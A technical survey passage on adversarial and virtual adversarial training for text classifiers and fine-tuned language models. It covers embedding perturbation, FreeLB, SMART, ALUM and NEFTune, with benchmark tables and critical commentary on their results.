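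Swapping whole words avoids such mixtures, but a word's meaning depends on its context, so a swap that is harmless in one sentence can reverse the meaning of another. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that there is no reliable way to build label-preserving swaps without people checking them.

### Perturbing the sequence of embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed word embeddings rather than the words themselves. Their classifier looks up each word's embedding and passes the embeddings to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads them in order and updates a summary of the text after each one. After the last word, a small final network turns the summary into label probabilities.

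Let s be the embeddings of a text joined end to end into one long vector. Every number in s can change by any amount, and backpropagation gives the gradient for each of them. The labelled version takes the Euclidean worst step:

δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛL(θ̂, s, y).

Training then minimises L(θ, s, y) + L(θ, s + δ, y), averaged over the labelled texts. The label-free version is VAT with one search iteration, which starts from a small random vector d:

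δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, where g = ∇_d KL( p(s; θ̂) ‖ p(s + d; θ̂) ).

The radius ε limits the perturbation of the whole text. The average review in IMDB, a collection of film reviews marked positive or negative, has 239 words, and each embedding had 256 numbers, so s has about 61,000 entries. With entries of typical size one, its length is about 247. Miyato and colleagues tuned ε for each method but report that 5, or 2% of that length, worked very well for both. The gradient determines how far each word's embedding moves. Words with little influence on the prediction barely move, but a decisive word can move by most of the 5, compared with a typical embedding length of √256 = 16.

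### The scaling loophole

A network learns its embeddings during training, whereas pixel values come with the data. It can therefore reduce the adversarial loss by making its embeddings larger, without becoming any more stable.

Suppose one number in an embedding is 2 and the next layer multiplies it by a weight of 3, so it contributes 6 to a score. A perturbation of 0.5 changes this contribution by 1.5. If we multiply all the embeddings by ten and divide the weights applied to them by ten, the contribution is still 20 × 0.3 = 6 and the network makes the same predictions on ordinary text, but the same perturbation now changes the score by only 0.15. A perturbation radius of 5 now has the same effect as a radius of 0.5 had before.

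To close this loophole, Miyato and colleagues replaced each embedding vₖ with a normalised version:

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v), where E(v) = Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ and Var(v) = Σⱼ fⱼ(vⱼ − E(v))².

Here fⱼ is the frequency of word j in the training texts, and the calculation treats each of the 256 coordinates separately. If all the embeddings grow tenfold, so do the numerator and the denominator, and v̄ₖ stays the same. Weighting by frequency keeps the spread of the embeddings constant over words as they occur in running text. Without the weights, the many rare words would dominate the average, and the embeddings of common words could still grow.

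Normalising the embeddings did not improve accuracy by itself. Without any perturbation, the IMDB error was 7.33% with the original embeddings and 7.39% with normalised ones, so the gains from adversarial training can't be a side effect of normalising.

Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same inflation in 2014 in hidden layers whose units have no upper limit. In a network with units that level off, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input. Rotating the activations instead of adding a vector to them also removed the advantage of larger activations, since a rotation changes a vector in proportion to its length, but it regularised much less than perturbing the input. Word embeddings can also grow until a perturbation is relatively small, because they are learned too. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) describes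 them as the first latent state of a language model, and later methods perturb deeper states as well. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), for example, uses PGD to find perturbations of a language model's hidden states, usually within a Euclidean radius.

Another remedy is to make the perturbation proportional to the embedding. *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* (2018) does this by multiplying each number in the embeddings by an adversarially chosen factor close to one.

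Normalised embeddings also make it easier to choose a radius. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, note that a normalised input with D numbers has an expected squared length of D. They set the radius ε to α√D, so that α is the size of the perturbation relative to the input, whatever the length of the sentence. A fixed radius of 5 is 2% of the length of the input vector for an average IMDB review, but about 5% for a review of 40 words. The best values of α in their experiments were 0.01 and 0.05, below and above the 2% for IMDB.

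### Results on five text collections

Miyato and colleagues tested the method on film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), electronics reviews (Elec), news articles (RCV1) and Wikipedia pages (DBpedia). All the models started from a language model trained on the available text, so even the baseline had benefited from unlabelled data. The table gives test error for the unidirectional LSTM.

| Dataset | Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual | Both |
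|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | – |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |

On IMDB, virtual adversarial training misclassified 370 fewer of the 25,000 test reviews than the baseline. Two controls used random noise instead of the worst-case perturbation. The error was 7.20% with noise on only the labelled reviews and 6.78% with noise on both labelled and unlabelled reviews. So when only labelled reviews were used, nearly all of the improvement came from searching for the worst-case perturbation. When unlabelled reviews were added, training for stable predictions under random noise produced about 40% of the improvement, and the search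 produced the rest.

The learning curves suggest that the unlabelled reviews helped by reducing overfitting. Adversarial training on labelled reviews eventually overfitted, and its loss rose on both ordinary and perturbed test reviews. Virtual adversarial training, which also used the unlabelled reviews, kept both losses low. Its 5.91% error was about the same as the previous best, 5.94%, which came from a more complicated model that read each review in both directions.

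Rotten Tomatoes is the exception, because virtual adversarial training alone raised the error there from 17.9% to 19.1%. Each training step used 64 labelled texts for the ordinary loss and 512 texts for the virtual one. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the labelled texts, which were few and averaged only 20 words, provided too weak a signal, so training made the network's predictions stable at the expense of accuracy. This is plausible because the virtual loss does not depend on whether a prediction is right. Adding the labelled adversarial loss brought the error down to 16.6%.

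Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) reimplemented the method in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* and did not see the same failure. Virtual adversarial training alone reduced the error on Rotten Tomatoes from 17.36% to 14.26%, again with unlabelled Amazon reviews, so short texts and few labels do not by themselves make the method fail. They chose when to stop training based on performance on held-out data, whereas the 2016 experiments ran for a fixed number of steps. This may explain the difference, although other settings also changed.

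### How "good" and "bad" moved apart

A language model learns to predict words from their context, so it gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. "Good" and "bad" can describe the same films, actors and plots, so pretraining puts them close together. This is a problem for a sentiment classifier, because a small change to a word's embedding can reverse the meaning of a review.

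Miyato and colleagues ranked the neighbours of each word by cosine distance, which is zero for vectors that point the same way and one for vectors at right angles. In the baseline, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", at a distance of 0.361. Training with random noise moved it only to sixth place, at 0.377. After adversarial training it was 19th, at 0.463, and after virtual adversarial training it was 21st, at 0.464. "Good" also fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". The network had to make the same prediction when embeddings moved a little, which was easier once words with opposite effects on the label were further apart.

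These are a few hand-picked words, and a broader measurement found a smaller effect. Yasunaga and colleagues trained networks to label each word with its part of speech, then measured the average cosine similarity between words of the same class, such as nouns or verbs. For English, it was 0.359 before training, 0.422 after ordinary training and 0.424 after adversarial training, so nearly all of the increase came from ordinary training. Larger perturbations raised the similarity to 0.436 at α = 0.1, but tagging was most accurate at smaller values, so higher similarity did not always mean better predictions.

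Their tagging results show that the gain in clean accuracy extends beyond classifying whole texts. Accuracy rose in all 27 languages tested, by 0.25 percentage points on average. The gain was 0.35 points for languages with little training data and 0.20 for the others. In English, accuracy improved on rare words but fell from 92.25% to 92.01% on words that never appeared in training.

### A regulariser and not a defence

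An attacker who submits a review can choose only its words, and the classifier looks up each word's embedding in a fixed table. A perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, so the attacker can't produce one by changing the text, and an outsider presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed their method only as a way to regularise a classifier. They reported error on unmodified text and made no claim about attackers.

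Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, since it can make changes that no edit can produce. It can move embeddings in more directions, but not as far. If "good" and "bad" both have the typical embedding length of 16, the baseline's cosine distance of 0.361 puts them about 13.6 apart. That is well over twice the radius of 5, which limits the total perturbation across the whole review. By the same estimate, even the nearest neighbour of "great" after adversarial training, at a cosine distance of about 0.16, is 9 away. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, observed directly that, with the settings that gave the best accuracy, perturbed embeddings usually remained closer to the original word than to any other. Training within such a radius therefore gives no guarantee against even a single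 swapped word, and tests with real edits are needed to show whether it helps in practice.

### Pointing perturbations towards real words

Sato and colleagues wanted perturbations that people could read as word substitutions. Their method, iAdvT-Text, lets an embedding move only along the lines that connect it to the embeddings of other words. For a word with embedding w and another word with embedding wₖ, the direction is

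dₖ = (wₖ − w)/‖wₖ − w‖₂,

and the perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions, Σₖ αₖdₖ. The search now looks for the worst weights instead of the worst vector. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights in the text and scales the result to length ε. The label-free version, iVAT-Text, uses the gradient of the KL divergence instead.

The method uses only the ten nearest neighbours of each word, because the computation needed to consider every pair of words would grow with the square of the vocabulary. It finds these neighbours again at every training step. Each 256-dimensional embedding can then move only within a space of at most ten dimensions. This restriction did not reduce accuracy on most datasets, although Sato and colleagues had expected it to. The table shows test error, and AdvT-Text and VAT-Text are the paper's names for the two unrestricted methods.

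| Dataset | Baseline | AdvT-Text | iAdvT-Text | VAT-Text | iVAT-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% | 5.69% | 5.66% |
| Elec | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% | 5.66% | 5.18% |
| RCV1 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% | 11.80% | 11.68% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% | 14.26% | 14.12% |
| DBpedia | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.93% |

The difference on IMDB is about ten reviews in 25,000, and on DBpedia the restricted methods were slightly worse. The gains on Elec and Rotten Tomatoes are larger. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of direction, because Sato and colleagues set ε to 5 for the unrestricted methods and 15 for their own, in which ε limits the weights and not the perturbation. The RCV1 baseline was also weak, with 12.01% error against 7.40% in 2016, which they attribute to limited resources for pretraining. When Barham and Feizi adapted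 the same code for a new IMDB experiment, both labelled methods had 6.42% error, compared with 7.31% for the pretrained baseline. Restricting the directions seems to reduce accuracy slightly or not at all, and there is little evidence that it improves accuracy.

It does provide a way to inspect the classifier. In one positive review, the strongest perturbation of "better" pointed towards "worse". In a grammatical error detection task, the perturbation of a wrongly used "practise" pointed towards the correct word, "play". The closest match for the unrestricted perturbation was a misspelt "UNFORTUNETELY". Sato and colleagues also replaced the word with the largest perturbation by the word it pointed to. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" turned a correct negative prediction into a positive one. This produces real text that fools the classifier, but they give only examples and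 no success rate.

The change from "better" to "worse" also exposes a weakness, because a full substitution could make the review negative while training still used the positive label. A perturbation also doesn't always point towards a word, because the weights can be negative, as Barham and Feizi note. If the loss rises by 3 per unit of movement towards one neighbour and falls by 4 per unit towards another, the weights are 0.6ε and −0.8ε, and the embedding mostly moves away from the second word. Interpreting this as a substitution by the first word ignores the larger part of the change.

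Barham and Feizi's variant moves each embedding towards a single neighbour and leaves the 75% of words with the smallest perturbations untouched. They measured how natural the perturbed text was by its perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the text lower probability. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.93, compared with 119.02 when perturbed by their variant, 122.53 by AdvT-Text and 123.86 by iAdvT-Text. Barham and Feizi take their results as strong evidence that more realistic adversarial examples regularise better, but their variant had 6.46% error, marginally above the 6.42% of both AdvT-Text and iAdvT-Text. Pretraining had by then brought a larger gain on IMDB. ULMFiT, a 2018 method that adapts a pretrained language model to a new task, had reached 4.6% error.

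## How was the method adapted to large pre-trained language models?

By 2019, most work on language understanding started from a large pretrained model. BERT, released in 2018, first learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on labelled examples of a single task. The base version of BERT has 110 million weights, and RoBERTa-large, a successor trained on about ten times as much text, has 356 million. Many tasks have only a few thousand labelled examples, so models of this size overfit easily and could benefit from a regulariser such as adversarial training. However, the amount of computation required for the inner search made adversarial training difficult to use on such large models.

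PGD training with K steps requires K + 1 gradients per update, compared with one for ordinary training. Each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network.

### Reusing gradients

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) avoided this overhead for image classifiers. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the input can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, but PGD uses the weight gradient only from its last pass. "Free" training uses both gradients from every pass, updating the perturbation once to increase the loss and the weights once to reduce it.

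A perturbation needs several steps to become strong, so free training repeats each minibatch, the small group of examples used for one update, m times in a row. It also divides the number of passes over the dataset by m, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, PGD training with seven steps took 5,418 minutes and reached 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Free training with eight repeats took 785 minutes and reached 85.96% and 46.82%. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and reached 95.01% clean accuracy but gave no robustness. With two repeats instead of eight, free training had higher clean accuracy (91.45%) but lower robust accuracy (33.92%).

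The method has a weakness that Zhu and colleagues call the stale-gradient problem. It updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time, so the new perturbation is chosen to increase the loss under the old weights, while the new weights are trained against the old perturbation. This mismatch probably grows with the step size.

YOPO, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *You Only Propagate Once*, saves computation in a different way. A perturbation affects the network only through the first layer, f₀, so the chain rule gives

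∇_δ L = p · ∇_δ f₀(x + δ),

where p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p requires a full pass through the network, but the other factor involves only one layer. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed and takes n cheap steps. It does this m times, adds up the weight gradients and then updates the weights once. With m = 5 and n = 2, the perturbation takes ten steps for the price of about five full passes. On MNIST, YOPO needed 250 seconds to match results that took 40-step PGD training more than 1,250 seconds.

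Zhu and colleagues point out that the shortcut does little if the first layer is linear. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so its gradient is the same everywhere. Since p is also fixed, all n steps are identical and amount to one step n times as long. The first layer in the original YOPO experiments was linear in this sense.

### FreeLB step by step

Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", for fine-tuning language models. It keeps YOPO's single weight update but drops the first-layer shortcut. For each minibatch, the algorithm does the following:

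1. Look up the embeddings X of the word fragments in each text.
2. Draw a random starting perturbation δ₀. Each of its N entries is a random number between −ε and ε, divided by √N.
3. Run the model on X + δ and compute the gradient of the labelled loss for both the weights and the embeddings.
4. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total.
5. Move δ a distance α along the embedding gradient. If its Euclidean length now exceeds ε, shrink it to ε.
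6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until they have run K times.
7. Update the weights once, using the total.

The weights stay fixed throughout the search, so each perturbation is computed against the current model. With K search steps, FreeLB needs K pairs of forward and backward passes per update, one fewer than PGD. It is "free" only compared with PGD, since it does not shorten training to offset the extra passes. Zhu and colleagues used two or three steps on most tasks, which takes roughly two or three times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning.

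PGD trains only on the final perturbation, whereas FreeLB averages the gradients from K different perturbations. This has the same effect as a minibatch K times as large, hence the "large batch" (LB) in its name. The first perturbation is the random start, and the one produced by the last ascent step is not used. With K = 2, half of the weight gradient therefore comes from a random perturbation.

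The stated radius can also be misleading. For RTE, a small task described below, the best settings were ε = 0.15, α = 0.03 and K = 3. The random start has a length of about ε/√3, or 0.087, and the two ascent steps that affect training can extend it to at most 0.147. The perturbations used for training therefore never reach the limit of 0.15.

FreeLB does not normalise the embeddings, unlike the 2016 text method of Miyato and colleagues. In principle, the embeddings could therefore grow during training until the perturbations have little effect, but fine-tuning is probably too short, and changes the weights too slowly, for them to grow much.

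### Keeping the dropout mask fixed

RoBERTa uses dropout during fine-tuning, so each forward pass normally switches off a different random set of units, called the dropout mask. This interferes with the inner search because each ascent step computes its gradient on a slightly different network. A perturbation that raises the loss under one mask may raise it less under another. FreeLB uses the same mask for all K steps on a minibatch and draws a new one for the next minibatch, so dropout still regularises the model.

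Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on three tasks. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and its score is a correlation that is 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The score was 67.57 with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.31 with FreeLB and changing masks, and 71.12 with FreeLB and a fixed mask, so about half of the gain depended on keeping the mask fixed. In RTE, the model judges whether one text follows from another. Accuracy rose from 85.61% with ordinary fine-tuning to 87.14% with changing masks and 88.13% with a fixed one. In MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, the corresponding figures were 90.69%, 90.93% and 91.42%.

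### Results on GLUE

CoLA, RTE and MRPC belong to GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks. On its hidden test sets, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. RTE accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1%, while the F1 score on MRPC fell from 88.9 to 88.1. For RoBERTa-large, the overall score rose from 88.5, which the leaderboard listed as an ensemble score, to 88.8 with an ensemble of seven FreeLB models per task.

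The development sets have public labels, so single models can be compared on them. The table gives scores for RoBERTa-large with each form of training. The adversarial training scores are medians over five random seeds.

| Task | Training examples | Published RoBERTa | PGD | Free training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
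| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 90.6 |

FreeLB did best on every task, but the gains were substantial only on the two smallest datasets, where results also vary most between runs. On RTE, Zhu and colleagues' own runs of ordinary fine-tuning had a median of 85.61% and a standard deviation of 1.67 points, compared with 88.13% and 1.21 points for FreeLB. On CoLA, the median rose from 67.57 to 71.12, with standard deviations of 1.30 and 0.90. The CoLA gain is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, but the RTE gain is less clearly so. Zhu and colleagues also picked the best radius, step size and number of steps for each task, presumably on the same development sets used to report these results, which would inflate the results somewhat.

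ALBERT, another pretrained model, also improved on all eight GLUE tasks reported, by 1.7 points on CoLA but only 0.1 on MNLI. RoBERTa's test accuracy rose from 64.44% to 65.36% on a difficult set of school science questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, its development accuracy rose from 77.56% to 78.81%, but its test score of 72.2% barely exceeded the published 72.1% for ordinary RoBERTa.

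Zhu and colleagues also tried YOPO on language models, treating the whole first transformer block as the first layer to avoid the linearity problem. Its best scores were 87.05 on RTE, 70.40 on CoLA and 90.69 on MRPC, all below FreeLB's. On the larger tasks, where they gave YOPO a longer total step, the two methods scored almost the same. YOPO's extra first-layer steps seem to add little.

### How much the loss rises nearby

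Zhu and colleagues also tested whether FreeLB makes a model more stable around ordinary examples. For each development example that all the models classified correctly, they ran 2,000 steps of PGD on the embeddings to find the largest increase in loss within a radius chosen for that example. Starting the search from 100 random points gave almost the same maximum each time, which suggests the search was reliable.

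On CoLA, the median increase was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.01282 after PGD training and 0.00014 after FreeLB. PGD training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning there, with an increase about 21 times as large. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning on RTE and MRPC, and FreeLB did best on all three tasks.

Part of the PGD result on CoLA reflects the PGD-trained model's lower confidence. Its median loss on the unperturbed sentences was 0.0436, compared with 0.0005 for the ordinary model. When a model is nearly certain of the right answer, a given change in its output scores multiplies the loss by roughly the same factor whatever the initial loss, so a model with a higher initial loss shows a larger absolute increase. Relative to each model's initial loss, the increase was about 117% for ordinary training, 29% for PGD and 19% for FreeLB. These ratios of medians are only a rough guide,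 but they suggest that PGD had not made the predictions less stable.

A smaller increase in loss did not always mean higher accuracy. The PGD model scored higher than the ordinary one on CoLA, 70.84 against 69.91. On MRPC, the ordinary model was the most accurate at 91.67%, while the PGD and FreeLB models both reached 91.17%. The test also uses perturbed embeddings rather than edited text. Researchers later adapted FreeLB into FreeLB++ to defend against word-substitution attacks, and VILLA applied FreeLB to models that combine images and text.

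### SMART: smoother predictions and smaller updates

FreeLB uses the correct labels to choose its perturbations. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied VAT's label-free approach to fine-tuning and added a second penalty to stop the model from changing too quickly.

The first penalty compares the predictions P and Q for the original and perturbed embeddings using a symmetric divergence, KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P). Unlike ordinary KL divergence, this sum does not depend on which prediction comes first. For predictions of 90/10 and 60/40, the two terms are about 0.23 and 0.31, for a total of 0.54. For tasks that predict a number, SMART uses the squared difference between the two outputs.

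As in VAT, the search starts from a small random perturbation. It then takes one gradient step and clips every coordinate to a magnitude of at most 0.00001. RoBERTa-large's embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, so the perturbation of a 100-token text can have a Euclidean length of at most about 0.003. FreeLB's radius on RTE was nearly 50 times larger.

At each update, the second penalty, called the proximal term, measures the symmetric divergence between the model's predictions and those of a running average of its earlier versions, both on unperturbed text. The penalty depends on how much the predictions change, however much the weights change. Jiang and colleagues note that this is the Mean Teacher method from semi-supervised learning. They use it to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

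SMART raised BERT-base accuracy on the MNLI development set from 84.5% to 85.6% and on RTE from 63.5% to 71.2%. With RoBERTa-large, it reached 91.1% on MNLI and 92.0% on RTE, compared with 90.6% and 88.1% for FreeLB, though FreeLB was slightly better on CoLA. Jiang and colleagues report that SMART beat FreeLB on six of eight tasks, but the claim for MRPC is doubtful because they compare SMART's F1 score of 92.1 with a FreeLB score of 91.4 that Zhu and colleagues label as accuracy. SMART's accuracy on MRPC was 89.2%.

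On the GLUE test sets, a single RoBERTa-large model with SMART scored 88.4, just below the FreeLB ensemble. T5, which has 11 billion weights, scored 89.7. A system that combined SMART with training on several tasks, data augmentation and some ensembling reached 89.9, the highest score at the time.

The ablation, which removes one penalty at a time from the BERT-base version, shows how much the two overlap.

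| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | SMART without adversarial penalty | SMART without proximal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

On MNLI, most of the gain disappears without the adversarial penalty. On RTE, either penalty alone gives nearly all of the 7.7-point improvement, so limiting how fast the predictions change works almost as well there as searching for perturbations. The results include no measure of variation between runs, which makes the smaller differences less certain.

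### ALUM: perturbations during pretraining

Liu, Cheng and colleagues applied the VAT loss to pretraining as well as fine-tuning in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020). Their method, ALUM, uses one search step and omits SMART's proximal term because they found that the term added substantial computation and was largely unnecessary.

They avoid labels in pretraining because BERT learns by recovering a hidden word, and several words may fit the gap. In "She drank a cup of ___", both "tea" and "coffee" make sense, even if the original word was "tea". A perturbation chosen to raise the loss on "tea" may push the model towards another good answer. The label-free loss instead penalizes changes in the model's whole distribution over words. They gave this loss ten times the weight of the ordinary loss in pretraining and equal weight in fine-tuning.

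To limit computation, Liu and colleagues trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps and used ALUM for the next 500,000. They also trained a control model normally for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. This implies that an adversarial step took slightly more than twice as long as an ordinary one. All three models in the table were then fine-tuned normally. SQuAD is a reading comprehension benchmark, and its second version includes questions that the text does not answer.

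| Pretraining | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| ALUM in the second half | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

Longer training accounts for a third to a half of the difference between the first and last rows. The rest is a more relevant measure of what ALUM adds, because it is the difference between models with similar training time.

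RoBERTa had already trained for so long that 100,000 more ordinary steps raised its MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%. The same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%. RTE accuracy rose from 86.6% to 87.3%. Scores on the other GLUE tasks changed less, and the score on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, fell from 92.4 to 92.1. Fine-tuning with SMART after ALUM pretraining improved results slightly further, for example from 93.0% to 93.4% on SNLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another.

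Liu and colleagues also report better results on ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool earlier models. BERT-base had 47.8% test accuracy with longer ordinary pretraining and 50.1% with ALUM. This is evidence of better performance on hard questions, but it does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts the text to the model under test.

FreeLB sets one radius for the whole text, so most of the perturbation can fall on a few influential words. *TAVAT* (2020), short for token-aware virtual adversarial training, instead controls how far the embedding of each token (a word or word fragment) can move.

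### Is the worst direction needed?

The main experiments on FreeLB, SMART and ALUM do not include the same training with random perturbations, a control that was important in the earlier work on VAT. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested random noise on larger models that generate text, during instruction tuning, in which a model learns to answer requests from examples of instructions and responses.

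NEFTune draws a random number between −1 and 1 for every entry in the embeddings, multiplies it by α/√(Ld) and adds it to the entry. L is the number of tokens and d is the number of entries per embedding. The Euclidean length of the noise is about α/√3. FreeLB uses the same random start, with a different name for the parameter. With K = 1, FreeLB would be the same method as NEFTune, because it would update the weights before using any ascent step.

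The values of α were 5, 10 and 15. For a 512-token text in LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, α = 5 changes each number by at most 0.0035. In a sample of 5,200 training texts, every embedding stayed closer to its original token than to any other, even at the largest setting.

The main test was AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2-7B's answers after training on each of four instruction datasets.

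| Training data | Ordinary tuning | With NEFTune |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79% | 64.69% |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34% | 79.60% |
| ShareGPT | 68.74% | 76.28% |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00% | 70.61% |

The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, trained on Evol-Instruct, improved from 75.03% to 88.81%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so the gain was in the style or quality of written answers. The gain was smaller with QLoRA, a tuning method that saves memory by training only a small set of added parameters. With ChatGPT as the judge, LLaMA-2-7B trained on Alpaca this way rose from 26.71% to at most 31.43%.

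Jain and colleagues suggest that noise reduces overfitting to the wording and length of the training answers. The model tuned with noise had a higher loss on its training data but a slightly lower loss on another instruction dataset. Freezing the embeddings preserved most of the gain, so most of it did not come from changes to the embeddings themselves.

NEFTune made answers much longer, and judges tend to prefer long answers, so length might explain why they favored it. When LLaMA-2-7B was trained on Alpaca, NEFTune increased its average answer from 375 to 1,062 characters. To test this explanation, Jain and colleagues made a LLaMA-1 model trained without NEFTune write longer answers, either by asking it for a long and comprehensive response or by preventing it from stopping before 250 tokens.

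| LLaMA-1-7B trained on Alpaca | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 32.36% | 375 |
| Prompt for a long, comprehensive answer | 48.01% | 621 |
| Minimum of 250 tokens | 38.58% | 1,111 |
| NEFTune | 61.99% | 1,058 |

Asking the model for more detail recovered about half of the improvement, even though the answers were still much shorter than NEFTune's. Forcing it to continue made the answers as long as NEFTune's but helped much less, perhaps because the model had already finished its answer. Length therefore doesn't explain the whole gain. But neither control compares answers that are equally long and equally natural, so it's unclear how much of the rest comes from better content.

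A small human comparison also supports a gain, though a smaller one. The researchers themselves judged pairs of answers to 140 instructions without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred NEFTune in 88 cases, the ordinary model in 30 and neither in 22, which gives NEFTune a win rate of 74.6% excluding ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate on the same pairs was 92.8%, which suggests that the automatic evaluation exaggerated the difference.

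Jain and colleagues compared NEFTune with FreeLB on LLaMA-1-7B, using Evol-Instruct for training and ChatGPT as the judge. Ordinary tuning scored 62.30%, FreeLB 63.48% after they tuned its settings, and NEFTune's random noise 67.45%. This reverses the result from VAT, where the worst direction clearly beat random noise. However, this is a single comparison on a test that favors long answers, and Jain and colleagues do not report the length of FreeLB's answers. The results give no sign that FreeLB's extra computation is worthwhile for instruction tuning. They don't settle whether it is worthwhile for classification, where answer length plays no part.

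### Use in 2025 and 2026

Free training is still used for image classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models with it to avoid the extra computation of PGD, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a comparison for newer fast methods. It is no longer exceptionally fast. *Fast is better than free* (2020) had already pointed out that it took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training could finish in minutes.

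Researchers have added FreeLB to other training methods. *RepCL* (2023), for example, uses the FreeLB loss when a text classifier learns new classes over time and revisits a few stored examples of the old ones. Overfitting is a particular risk with so few examples.

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026), a competition entry, compared FreeLB with a KL penalty, which requires less computation. The models were trained to decide whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of whether its conclusion sounds plausible. On English arguments with irrelevant premises added, a configuration with FreeLB and one with the KL penalty both had 99.47% accuracy and a ranking score of 57.53, compared with 98.95% and 45.99 for ordinary training. The team dropped FreeLB because it needed several passes per input, and a larger model with the KL penalty then achieved a perfect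 score.

The tie is weak evidence that the methods are equivalent. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of about 190 arguments, on which each of the two configurations would have made one mistake and ordinary training two. The FreeLB configuration also included a different consistency penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of perturbing embeddings. The KL penalty compared predictions for a simple argument and a more complicated rewording of it. Shaikh and colleagues could generate such pairs automatically because they knew each argument's logical form, which is not available in most language tasks.

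## Do classifiers trained this way resist real changes to the text?

A classifier that withstands every embedding perturbation within a given radius is guaranteed to withstand a word swap only if the substitute word's embedding lies within that radius. Zhu and colleagues call the adversary in FreeLB "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, but the claim needs this qualification.

### When does a ball contain a synonym?

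Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with "good" at (1, 0), "fine" at (0.8, 0.6) and "poor" at (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length one. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that, for such vectors, a cosine similarity of c corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √(2 − 2c). "Good" has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the other words, so both are about 0.63 away from it.

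A classifier that labels a word positive if its first coordinate is above 0.9 places "good" 0.1 from the boundary, so no perturbation of length 0.05 can change the word's label. The classifier is perfectly robust at this radius, yet replacing "good" with "fine" makes the label negative. A radius of 0.64 would cover "fine", but it would also cover "poor", and training would then push the classifier to label "poor" positive. A ball extends equally far in every direction, so it can't include one of these words without the other.

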